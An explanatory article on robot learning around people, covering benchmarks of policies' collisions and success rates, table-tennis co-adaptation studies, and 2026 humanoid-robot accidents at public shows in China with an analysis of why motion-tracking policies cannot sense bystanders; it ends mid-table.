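| Policy | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks | Episodes with a collision | Average closest approach | Time within 10 cm |
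|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed expert | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Uninformed expert | 38% | 54% | 0% | 97% | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 16% | 16% | 9% | 31% | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 11% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 17% | 4% | 6% | 13% | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 11% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

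All the demonstrations had a person in them, so a lack of people in training can't explain these low scores. The policies did get some useful information from the camera images. Under interruption, all four did slightly better than the uninformed expert, and ACT put food into a skillet in 51% of interrupted episodes. But under co-presence, the best learned policy succeeded only 31% of the time, compared with 97% for a program that takes no account of the person.

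Policies that succeeded more often were not necessarily safer. π0 succeeded nearly twice as often as ACT, but it also collided twice as often and came almost 4 cm closer to the person on average. Success and collisions can rise together, even though a collision makes an episode a failure, because most failures involve no contact. A policy that fumbles the first grasp and gets stuck may never reach the part of the table where the person is working, while a better policy that gets that far has more opportunities both to finish and to hit someone. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether this explains ACT's lower collision rate, and a low success rate does not always mean fewer collisions, since SmolVLA had both the lowest success rate and the most collisions. A buyer who chose among these four policies by success rate alone would pick π0, which touched the person in one episode out of five.

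### What training with simulated people added

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on demonstrations with people present. For each of 25 tasks, they trained one ACT policy from scratch on 300 demonstrations without a person and another on 300 demonstrations of the matching task with a person. The policies trained without people succeeded in 42% of episodes when no person was present, but in only 10% when one was. Training with people present raised the success rate around people to 15% and left the rate without people almost unchanged, at 41%.

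Adding a person lowered performance by 32 percentage points, and matched training recovered five of those points. The gain was largest under contribution (from 10% to 18%), then co-presence (14% to 19%) and interruption (5% to 8%). The researchers did not measure how much the results vary when the same policy is retrained, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

The co-presence result is the most surprising, because the person changes neither the goal nor the objects the robot needs. The person barely affected the uninformed expert's performance, but success for the policies trained without people fell from 42% to 14%. The most likely reason is that the expert reads object positions from the simulator, whereas ACT has to find them in a camera image that also contains a moving person. A learned policy also moves less accurately, so it may stray towards the person more often.

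The team then tested policies on a real tabletop arm, an xArm, which had to drop objects into a bin. They trained each policy on the same amount of data, all of it simulated, and ran 30 trials in each setting.

| Training data | Nobody present | Person helps | Person interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without people | 12 of 30 (40%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 0 of 30 |
| With a person, matched to the test | not tested | 10 of 30 (33%) | 0 of 30 |

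The improvement from four successes to ten is encouraging, but if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up by chance about one time in eight. The two zeros are also less informative than they look. By the rule of three, 0 successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. When ACT learned all 37 tasks together, it completed the interrupted version of this task in only 1% of simulated episodes, so the policy may have failed on the real arm because it had never learned the task properly, rather than because its skill was lost in the move from simulation. The real-arm results cover only task success, as the researchers left out co-presence because they could not measure the distance between arm and person precisely.

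In a second benchmark, *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got better results with interruptions on a real arm. They trained GR00T N1.5, a large pretrained model, on 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks with a person, and it succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When they first trained it on simulated episodes with an animated person, it succeeded in 13 of 30. In the task where a person interferes with the robot's work, successes rose from 0 of 10 to 4 of 10. They did not try adding simulated episodes without a person, so part of the gain may come from extra practice with the arm.

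### Clumsy hands or missed cues

One could object that HARP-Bench mainly shows how clumsy these policies are. Zhou and colleagues classify 60 to 66% of the learned policies' failures as errors of manipulation or recovery, and only 22 to 27% as collisions. Most of the rest are errors of intent, such as choosing the wrong object or ignoring a cue. (The collision share fits π0 and SmolVLA, but ACT's collision rate implies a share of only about 11% for that policy, so the classification probably uses a different sample or a different way of counting.)

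The objection has considerable merit. In the 25-task experiment, the policies trained without people failed 58% of the time with nobody there and 90% of the time with a person present. If a person's presence never turned a failure into a success, roughly two-thirds of the failures around people would have happened in an empty workspace too.

However, the manipulation category also includes failures to recover after the person has moved something, which a robot working alone would never face. In bowl stacking, the trouble was plainly the changed situation. π0 completed the stack in 93% of episodes when the person was only nearby, but in 32% when the person picked up one of the bowls to look at it and 2% when the person helped by stacking a bowl. ACT's success rate fell from 77% to 2% and 1%, respectively. The pattern is not universal, since ACT's success at putting food into the skillet was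 about the same with or without an interruption.

The models' age also matters. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and the newer π0.5 on the same simulated tasks involving stand-ins for people. Depending on the difficulty, π0 succeeded in 21 to 30% of runs and π0.5 in 83 to 89%. On harder tasks that required steering around a hand holding an object, π0.5 succeeded in 51 to 59%. At the highest difficulty of these tasks, it failed in about half its runs but collided in only 10%. Many failures across the benchmark were overcautious stops or wavering movements that used up the time. HARP-Bench's scores would probably be much higher with π0.5.

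But a newer model may not help as much when a person interferes. In HRIBench, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 both succeeded in 53% of episodes when a person gave directions. When a person worked with the robot, π0.5 succeeded in 46% and GR00T N1.5 in 50%. When a person disrupted the task, both fell to 10%, the same as ACT. Liu and colleagues found that the policies often continued with their original plan after the disruption. Better handling seems to help most when the robot mainly has to steer around a person, and least when the person's actions make its plan obsolete.

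### Finishing the job unsafely

In HARP-Bench, a robot that hits the person and then completes its task simply counts as a failure. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, recorded the two outcomes separately. Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 97 simulated tasks with hazards involving objects. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. If it moves the can first, the bottle falls, although an ordinary test would still record a success once the can reaches the plate. For each policy, the overall success rate is a sum:

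$$\text{success} = \text{safe success} + \text{unsafe success}$$

Across four current policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, 33.7% of runs succeeded but only 9.8% succeeded safely, so about 71% of the successes involved a safety violation. Adding a general request for safety to the instruction raised the safe success rate only to 10.1%. Naming the specific hazard lowered it to 5.9%, because the policies then completed fewer tasks overall. Luo and colleagues also warn against trusting a low violation rate by itself, since a policy that rarely acts can have one too. GR00T left the fewest unsafe final states, possibly because it seldom got as far as putting the object down.

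SafeStage exists only in simulation, but *ManiGuard* (2026), another benchmark that scores safe success, reports that the same unsafe behaviours recurred on a physical robot.

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from comparing scenes in which a familiar movement was safe with scenes in which the surroundings made it hazardous. On average, five policies chose the same action in both kinds of scene about 86% of the time, and 83% of their runs in the hazardous scenes ended in harm such as a fall or collision. On physical robots, the harm rate was 82% over 420 trials. The policies identified the right object every time in simulation, and human volunteers could usually spot the danger from the same images. The hazards were in place before the robot started, so they were an easier problem than HARP-Bench's interruptions, which the robot has to notice during a movement.

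### What a script leaves out

HARP-Bench's collision rates don't predict how often a real robot would hit someone, because the scripted people don't react to the robot. Real people would avoid some of these collisions and cause others. The rates are more useful for comparing policies, because every policy faces the same script.

Since the animated person does not move out of the way, it may seem unfair to count some contacts against the robot. The informed expert avoided all contact, which shows that a robot with the right information could have done so. But that expert is also given the end state of the person's action, which a robot working near a real person would not have.

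Zhou and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The tasks mostly take place at a table and last only about 4 to 30 seconds. Success and distance don't directly measure whether the robot waited appropriately or made the person uncomfortable. The simulated people also express their intentions through a small set of prepared movements, which are much less varied than real communication.

More lifelike simulated people would make the test more convincing, but they might not train better robots. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), Jiang, Kulic and colleagues compared simulated people as training partners in two tasks, motorway driving and handing over an object. They scored each partner on its resemblance to recorded human behaviour, trained a policy with it by reinforcement learning, and then tested that policy with every partner. No measure of resemblance reliably identified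 the best training partner. In the handover task, one widely used measure gave the worst partner the best score at every setting they tried.

Even practising with the same type of partner used in the test did not always produce the best policy. Training with some simulated drivers that crashed in around half of their runs produced better driving policies than training with realistic ones, perhaps because the learner faced more difficult situations. Difficulty alone was not enough, since drivers that moved at random were poor partners. Jiang and colleagues tested these policies only with other simulated people, and their handover task reduces each hand to a moving point.

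## Table tennis: training for a person who reacts to the robot

Unlike the scripted people in HARP-Bench, real people get used to a robot. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) warns that actions a robot learned for working with someone "may fail after the human adapts to the robot". Table tennis is convenient for studying this problem because every shot is a response to the previous one and rally length is easy to measure.

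### Why a fixed model goes out of date

Let $\pi$ be the robot's policy and $h$ the person's behaviour, the rule by which they choose their next move. Together they determine the distribution of situations, $d(\pi, h)$, and the robot's average reward over those situations, $J(\pi, h)$. Since $h$ depends on $\pi$, write $h(\pi)$ for how people behave once they are used to $\pi$.

Suppose engineers record people with an old policy $\pi_0$, fit a simulated person $\hat h_0$ to the recordings, and train a new policy $\pi_1$ to score as well as possible with $\hat h_0$. In use, $\pi_1$ will meet people who behave like $h(\pi_1)$. The gap between the simulator's score and the real one has two parts:

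$$J(\pi_1,\hat h_0)-J(\pi_1,h(\pi_1)) = \underbrace{J(\pi_1,\hat h_0)-J(\pi_1,h(\pi_0))}_{\text{modelling error}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_1,h(\pi_0))-J(\pi_1,h(\pi_1))}_{\text{adaptation}}$$

More recordings and a better model reduce the modelling error but do not address the adaptation term, which would remain even if $\hat h_0$ copied the recorded people perfectly. The adaptation term can be negative, since people may learn to work around a robot's faults.

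A new policy leads to different situations even when the person never learns, because $d(\pi, h)$ depends on $\pi$ directly. A player with fixed habits sends back a different ball when the robot starts hitting harder. A simulation could reproduce this change only if it modeled the player's reactions instead of replaying the player's past shots.

One remedy is to record people playing with $\pi_1$, fit a new model to the recordings, train $\pi_2$ with that model, and repeat until the model stops changing. But the robot and the person could keep adapting to each other indefinitely, or they could settle into a poor routine, such as lobbing the ball softly to the same spot.

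Another remedy is to model how people adapt to the robot. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes robots that estimate how willing a person is to change their approach, for instance while carrying a table together. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) reports a test of the idea with 51 people. The robot kept to the better way of doing a task when the person was willing to change, and otherwise followed the person's preference. Teams did better with this robot than with one that always followed the person's preference, and people trusted the two robots about equally.

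### Cooking with a partner who learns

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how a program performs when it has never practised with people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish to add 20 points to their shared score.

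Programs that practise only against copies of themselves have beaten strong human players in games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that this success should not carry over to cooperation. In their example of a competitive game, the program plans for its opponent's best move and expects 3 points. A mistake by the opponent can only help it, and it gets 7. In their cooperative example, the program assumes its partner will make the best move. It expects 8 points but gets 1 if the partner errs.

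For each of five kitchen layouts, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. The first model served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a real person in simulated tests. They then compared agents trained with copies of themselves, with a population of other agents, or with the first human model. The agents in the first two groups scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but they struggled to match a program that only imitated human play when paired with the stand-in.

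Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model did better than both other kinds in three layouts and about as well as the better one in the other two. Over all layouts, their advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-trained agents and p < 0.01 against population-trained ones). The self-trained agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they played as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and they kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

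The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated stand-in could not do. If so, this adaptation would have helped the badly prepared agents most. The agents trained with the human model had no chance to learn to use people's adaptation, because that model never adapted.

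The study therefore supports training with a model of a person, even a crude one, but it also shows that a fixed model can do harm if it is inaccurate. In simulation, a planning program that relied on one of the two human models got stuck in loops when its partner followed the other, although both models came from the same pool of players.

An agent can train with varied partners instead of a model of one typical person, but results so far are mixed. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that trained with diverse partners but still ignored a person who wanted to make tomato soup, adding onions and spoiling the order. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, and one agent scored higher with them than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

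### A player in sixteen numbers

Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, applied the repeated refitting to a physical robot at Google. An industrial arm on rails held a paddle, and its job was to keep a rally going with a person for as long as possible. The researchers saw a chicken-and-egg problem: they needed recordings of people playing the robot to train it, but nobody could rally with an untrained robot. Their procedure, Iterative-Sim-to-Real, starts from a rough guess:

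1. A player lobs balls over the net while the robot does nothing.
2. Software fits a coarse model to those balls.
3. In simulation, the policy learns to return balls drawn from the model.
4. The physical robot plays with the same person for about two hours, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy.
5. The software adds the person's new shots to the collection and refits the model, and the policy goes back to the simulator for a shorter round of training.
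6. The cycle repeats. The team ran three rounds, or about six hours of play per person.

The model of the player consists of 16 numbers. For each shot, the software estimated the ball's starting position and velocity from its flight before the bounce. It discarded outliers and kept only the smallest and largest values, which gave six numbers for position, six for velocity and four for where the ball landed on the robot's side. The simulator then picked each value at random from its range, independently of the others.

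The simulated person is a ball launcher, with no body, arm or racket. The model leaves out spin, how often each kind of shot occurs, and any connection between one shot and the next. Abeyruwan and colleagues also list stamina, skill, intention and curiosity among the omissions. The model describes the balls in $d(\pi, h)$ but not the behaviour $h$ that produced them, so it was bound to go out of date when the robot's returns changed.

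One player's fastest shots towards the robot rose from 6.4 metres per second in the solo recording to 8.1 after one round of play and 8.8 after two. Much of the first increase probably reflects the change of activity, because the player was now returning a moving ball instead of lobbing one. The models generally changed much less at the second refit than at the first, which the team took as a sign that the models were converging. This is fairly weak evidence, because each refit kept the old shots and recorded the extremes of the whole set, which tend to move less as the set grows even if the player is still changing.

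### Where refitting helped

Five non-professional players took part, four of whom co-wrote the paper. Each trained their own set of policies. The main baseline learned in simulation from the first crude model and then got the same amount of practice with the person, without going back to the simulator. Players tested every policy over 50 rallies without knowing which one they faced. Hits by both sides counted toward the length of a rally. The researchers grouped the players by the rallies they achieved.

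| Players | Average rally over all ten policies tested | Refitting compared with the baseline | When the refitted policy was at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two beginners | 7.0 and 10.4 hits | about 70% longer | after two rounds, with no further gain |
| Two intermediate players | 14.0 and 16.8 hits | about 175% longer | after three rounds |
| One advanced player | 19.4 hits | much shorter | after one round |

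The final refitted policies averaged 22 hits per rally, and the longest rally was 150 hits. Across all five players, the average was only about 9% better than the baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant, because the advanced player's long rallies dominate the average. Without that player, the improvement was large and significant. But each player trained only one policy by each method, so there are only five pairs to compare, and refitting did better in four. If the methods were equally good, refitting would do better in at least four pairs about 20% of the time.

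Mutual adaptation seems to have hurt the advanced player's result. The refitted robot opened with a fast topspin return, the player answered with an even faster one, and the robot hit the next ball past the end of the table. The simulator did not model spin, so the policy could learn about it only during its few hours of real play. Abeyruwan and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but say they could not fully account for the result.

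The team also tested where the benefit came from. They trained another policy from the start on a late version of the player's model, then gave it only 35% of the real practice. With beginners and intermediate players, it did as well as the policy that had gone through all the rounds. So the benefit seems to come from knowing what kind of balls a person sends to this robot, and the repeated training matters mainly as a way to learn this. A good guess at those balls may sometimes be enough. In a small test with one player and no real practice, a range of shots that the team wrote by hand worked about as well as the fitted range, while a much wider range did about 40% worse.

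Refitting helped most clearly when the robot played with people it had not trained with. With these new players, the refitted policies kept about 70% of their performance and the baseline policies about 30%. This held for the advanced player's policies too. The refitted policies had practised on a wider range of balls, which probably prepared them for other people's habits. Such preparation is useful for any robot that learns from a few people and then has to work with many.

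### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Unlike a cooperative partner, an opponent tries to send balls the robot can't return. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, built a competitive successor at Google DeepMind. They dropped the 16 ranges because independent ranges generate balls that nobody hits, such as a very fast ball that also climbs steeply. Their simulator instead replayed real shots with small variations. Over three months and seven rounds of play against more than 50 people, the collection of rally shots grew from 2,600 to 14,200, and the robot was still improving at the end.

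The robot also no longer learned its skills while playing people, because that took six hours per person, which was too slow. Instead, it adapted during a match by choosing among 17 skills it had already learned. For the rallying skills, it tracked how well each one worked against the current opponent.

The robot won 13 of its 29 matches. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost to everyone better. It won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, but by the second game the more skilled players had found that it handled underspin badly. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments on the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won the match. The robot's results improved in the third game, which D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute to its adaptation to the opponent. But it could only choose among skills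 it already had, and its return rate fell to zero against heavy underspin.

This qualifies the argument by Carroll and colleagues that competition is the easier case. An opponent's mistakes can't hurt a program that plays perfectly, but if a program's training has left a gap, an opponent can find it.

Sony's robot Ace has since reached professional level. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals. The team had by then added shots from earlier matches, including practice against professionals, to the robot's training data. Sony AI says the robot "must progressively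 play stronger players in the real world" to learn how they play. This is the same cycle as in i-Sim2Real, on a larger scale and with much better simulated physics.

All eight professionals were new to Ace when they first played it, so the results are little evidence of how it would do against someone who had studied it for a month. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten and lost to Ace, found one weakness. Takenaka said in Ada Derana's *Ping-pong robot Ace makes history by beating top-level human players* that Ace returned complex serves with complex spin, but returned plain serves with a plainer ball that was easy to attack. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, think that Ace could eventually beat the top-ranked man, but that the adaptability of leading players may be an obstacle.

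*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) gives the cleanest test of training on balls that depend on the robot's own play. The researchers first taught a simulated humanoid to return balls from a preset range. They then trained two copies further with equal training budgets, one on more preset balls and the other in rallies against a slightly older version of itself. In simulated rallies, the second copy returned more balls and placed them more accurately. The physical robot later beat a recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9.

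Simulated rallies let the incoming balls change as the robot improves, without the need to record human players. But the simulated opponent is another robot that has the same body and plays the same way, and the finished policy keeps no lasting model of the person it faces. If the three games are listed in the order they were played, the human came closer to winning each time. That would be consistent with the person learning while the robot did not, but three games with one player are too few to establish this.

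People can also make a robot look better than it is. In August 2026, the Olympic champion Ding Ning exchanged 20 shots with a humanoid at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Luo Ping, who led one of the competing teams, told 新京报 that Ding was feeding balls to the robot to prolong the rally (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026). Even so, the balls went much further to the left and right than those it had handled comfortably in training, and Luo was surprised that it took long steps to reach them. The length of a rally depends on both players, and a champion can supply much of the skill. Abeyruwan and colleagues raise the same concern about expert players, who could keep a rally going by always sending the ball to the same place.

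### With a table in between

The table-tennis results concern coordination and provide almost no evidence about physical safety. The person stands at the far end of a table, and a mistake usually results in a lost ball. In i-Sim2Real, the training reward penalised the robot for hitting itself or the table but not for hitting the player, whose body was not included in the simulator.

Later projects protected people with rules and staff. D'Ambrosio and colleagues gave participants a safety briefing and kept team members standing by. Ace swings its racket at up to 22 metres per second, and Mukai and colleagues report that players may not enter its side of the court, although the normal rules would allow it. *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (2023) describes a robot built to play at close range with a human partner. It stops immediately if a camera system detects any part of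 the person's body in its zone, and its strokes never exceed 3.5 metres per second. At Ace's top speed, a racket has about 40 times as much kinetic energy as the same moving mass would have at 3.5 metres per second.

The argument about adaptation probably applies to safety. Someone who has worked for weeks beside a robot that always draws back may stop watching it and reach across its path later and more often than the careful staff in the training recordings. Those recordings would then understate how often the robot has to yield. None of these experiments measured this.

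Practicing with a person is also harder to do safely at close range. When exploration produced a bad movement in i-Sim2Real, the robot missed the ball. At a shared kitchen counter, a person would be within the robot's reach during the same six hours of practice, and a bad movement could hurt them unless the robot were too slow or too weak to do so.

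## The 2026 accidents with humanoid robots at public shows

In the table-tennis experiments, a table kept the player out of the robot's reach, but audiences at humanoid robot shows in China often had no such protection. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid doing a martial-arts routine at an amusement park in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, kicked a small boy in the stomach. Video of the kick spread around the world.

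The robot may have kicked and hurt the boy because it trained without people, but poor crowd control or a mistake by the operator could also explain the accident, and nobody has published the robot's software or records. Given how such routines are usually trained, the robot probably had no means of taking the boy into account.

### What happened in Urumqi

*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), an article in the Chinese news weekly 中国新闻周刊, reports that the robot's spinning kick hit a boy in the audience, who squatted down in pain. The park had put up no solid barrier, and many children were watching from close by. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, also notes the lack of clear barriers and adds that the exact cause of the kick was not established.

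The boy seems to have escaped serious injury. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) cites the newspaper Shanghai Daily for this and for the mother's complaint that staff were "slow to react". According to *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (TVB News, 2026), the parents went to the police, and critics faulted the attraction for not apologising. According to *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), the organisers said the boy did not need hospital treatment, but the only source it lists, an article by the technology site Futurism, contains no such statement.

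The robot was probably a G1, a small humanoid weighing about 32 kg made by the Chinese company Unitree. The AI Incident Database calls this likely, and Futurism writes that the robot "appears to be" one. 中国新闻周刊 names Unitree as the maker of a robot in a different accident but does not identify the Urumqi robot.

Accounts differ on who approached whom. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, cites the news agency Yonhap and writes that the boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* describes the robot dancing down an aisle of children before it kicked one of them. Both could be true, but in the first account the blame falls on whoever was supposed to keep the performance area clear, and in the second on whoever sent the robot down the aisle.

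The widely repeated claim that the robot was functioning "as intended" has almost no support. A line under the headline of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes the claim to engineers, but the article names no engineer and never returns to it. Futurism and Lim don't quote Unitree either. The phrase may well describe the robot's behavior accurately, but the line is not evidence that it does.

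Press estimates of the kick's force are also unreliable. Some articles base them on the strength of the robot's joints, but the force of a blow depends on the speed of the foot, the mass moving behind it and how far the body it hits gives way. Nobody has published measurements of these for the Urumqi kick.

Viral videos of violent robots also need checking. In the summer of 2026, a clip seemed to show an out-of-control G1 attacking people in China. 新黄河's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？实为印尼团队营销表演* (2026) reports that an Indonesian marketing team admitted staging it. The Urumqi video is more credible because the parents complained publicly and went to the police.

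### Accidents in Shaanxi, Chengdu and Xiangyang

In March 2026, a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face with its arm, probably in Shaanxi. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, places the accident in a shopping mall. Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* also gives Shaanxi, and describes the robot veering towards the spectators with its arms extended. Lim places the accident at a festival in Shanxi, a neighbouring province with a nearly identical name. Lim also identifies the robot as a G1, but that identification is weakly supported because the OECD summary does not name the maker.

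A month earlier, at a shopping mall in Chengdu, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a show and moved towards the crowd. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the robot knocked over an elderly person in the front row, who was bruised. This show had no physical barrier either.

The accident with the most clearly explained cause happened in November 2025 but became widely known only in August 2026. A five-year-old girl was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten when a Unitree robot raised its leg and kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) adds that staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public. According to 中国新闻周刊, a museum official said the operator was still in training, and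 the family repeatedly asked for proof of the operator's qualifications but got none. The parties later settled.

These cases can't show how often such accidents happen. Journalists hear about a show when it goes wrong and somebody films it, but nobody counts the shows without accidents, and there are probably a great many. 中国新闻周刊 cites a market estimate that robot rentals in China were worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026.

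### How a robot learns a spinning kick

The common method today for teaching a humanoid to kick is motion tracking, in which a policy learns to follow a recorded human movement while keeping its balance. Engineers could instead write the kick by hand, as a list of joint angles for each moment, but a humanoid on one leg falls over easily, and a fixed list can't correct for a slippery floor.

It starts with a person who performs the kick in a motion-capture suit or in front of a camera. Software then adapts the recording to the robot, whose legs have different proportions and whose joints have different limits. The result is a reference motion, which gives a target pose for every instant of the kick. The policy then practises the kick many thousands of times in a simulator, by reinforcement learning. A typical reward at time step $t$ has this form:

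$$r_t = \sum_k w_k \exp\left(-\frac{e_{k,t}^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right) - c_t$$

Each $e_{k,t}$ measures one kind of deviation from the reference, such as in joint angles, foot position or trunk speed. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that deviation matters, and $\sigma_k$ sets how much error the designer tolerates. The term $c_t$ is a penalty for jerky movements and joints pushed to their limits. A perfect match earns the full weight, an error of $\sigma_k$ earns 37% of it, and an error of twice that earns 2%. The simulator usually ends an attempt when the robot falls or strays too far from the reference, so the policy loses the reward it could still have earned.

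To prepare the policy for real floors, engineers add domain randomization, so that it learns to do well on average over many versions of the simulator:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is everything the simulator varies between runs, and $P$ is the range it draws those values from. For a kick, $\xi$ commonly includes floor friction, the mass of the robot's parts, motor strength and sudden shoves from random directions. The paving at an amusement park doesn't have to match any one simulated floor, as long as it falls within the range. The robot in Urumqi wore a blue clown wig, but the extra weight would hardly affect a policy trained this way.

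The methods are improving quickly. Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) describes OmniXtreme, a system that a Beijing research institute unveiled in March 2026. It uses a single algorithm to perform dozens of extreme movements, including backflips and martial-arts kicks. It learns in two stages, whereas the more traditional approach trains one policy for all the movements from scratch.

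### What the kicking policy senses

At each time step, a typical motion-tracking policy receives a short list of numbers:

$$o_t = (q_t,\ \dot q_t,\ \omega_t,\ g_t,\ a_{t-1},\ \phi_t)$$

The policy's inputs are the joint angles $q_t$, the joint speeds $\dot q_t$, the body's rate of rotation $\omega_t$, its tilt relative to gravity $g_t$, the policy's previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the current point in the reference motion $\phi_t$. The policy turns them into new motor targets, usually dozens of times per second. The inputs don't include camera images or the distance to the nearest object.

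If the robot in Urumqi ran a policy of this kind, the boy could not have changed the kick by stepping closer, because $o_t$ would have been the same whether he was there or not. He could have affected the kick only once the foot touched him and the impact disturbed the robot's joints and tilt. Even then, the policy would probably have responded to the impact as it would to a shove, because its training rewards it for absorbing shoves and returning to the reference motion. The randomisation used to keep the robot upright therefore also prepares it to continue moving after it hits someone.

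This isolation is deeper than in the HABIT experiment, where the robot's cameras could at least see a person's hand. To fix a kicking policy that cannot sense children, the designer would have to add virtual children to the simulator, give the policy a camera or some other sensor, and change the reward. Under the usual reward formula, a robot that cut its kick short to avoid hitting a child would lose most of its tracking reward for straying from the reference motion.

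Kowal describes the G1 as equipped to recognise its surroundings, and TechRadar notes that robots like it can avoid objects. Such a robot could still kick without sensing what is in front of it, because its kicking program may not use the camera that its walking program uses.

The same list of inputs may explain why robots drift towards the audience. A robot can't determine its position on the stage from joint angles and tilt alone. If its feet slip a few centimetres at every turn, the errors add up over a long dance, and the policy has no information it could use to correct them. The robot in Shaanxi might have veered for this reason, although an operator's mistake would look much the same on video.

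In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed martial arts near child performers on Chinese television's Spring Festival gala without hitting them, as The Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* reports. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* calls the routine fully autonomous, but a robot can run a routine without a human operator and still not react to people. The act was choreographed, so the children could learn where the robots would be at each moment. Children at an amusement park have had no such rehearsal, though the robot's routine may be just as fixed.

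### A fault, or the right kick in the wrong place

A robot malfunctions when a part breaks, a signal fails or a program crashes, and it then does something its designers did not train it to do. A robot that performs its routine correctly while a child is standing in the way has not malfunctioned in this sense. The two cases can look identical to the person who gets hit, but they need different repairs. Better motors and more reliable software would reduce malfunctions. If the robot in Urumqi performed its kick correctly, those improvements would not have protected the boy, and a more reliable policy would have been more likely to hit him.

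The tracking error $e_{k,t}$ offers a way to tell them apart. In a malfunction, the robot usually departs from its reference motion before it touches anyone. If the kick was correct, the error stays small until the moment of contact. (A robot can also follow its reference closely but in the wrong part of the stage, so investigators would need its position as well.)

The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a G1 that kicked an engineer in December 2025 while copying a person's movements. The robot probably moved correctly. If the person had just kicked, the robot did what the test required, and the engineer was standing too close.

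The OECD's summaries nevertheless describe this accident and those in Shaanxi and Chengdu as malfunctions. That label doesn't fit the Shaanxi summary's own account, in which the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. A robot that was never built to detect children during a dance would do the same when working properly.

The Chengdu accident is more likely to have involved a real fault, because the robot left its planned path. Such faults do occur. The Asia Business Daily's *Robocop T800 Patrols Chinese Streets* mentions an accident that may have been caused by signal interference leading to a software error. But drift could also have carried the Chengdu robot off course.

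Some accidents fall between the two categories. Futurism describes a G1 that lost its balance at a show earlier in 2026, fell, and thrashed its limbs on the ground, bloodying a man's nose. Futurism gives no cause, but one plausible explanation is that the policy was still running a routine meant for standing while the robot lay on its back. Since training attempts usually end when the robot falls, such a policy would have had almost no training in that position. The robot could then have thrashed even with every part working normally. This would be a distribution shift in the state of the robot's own body, and it could happen with no people nearby.

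### Barriers, operators and fixed routines

Several explanations for the Urumqi kick remain open. The table shows the public evidence for each and the records that would test it.

| Explanation | Public evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
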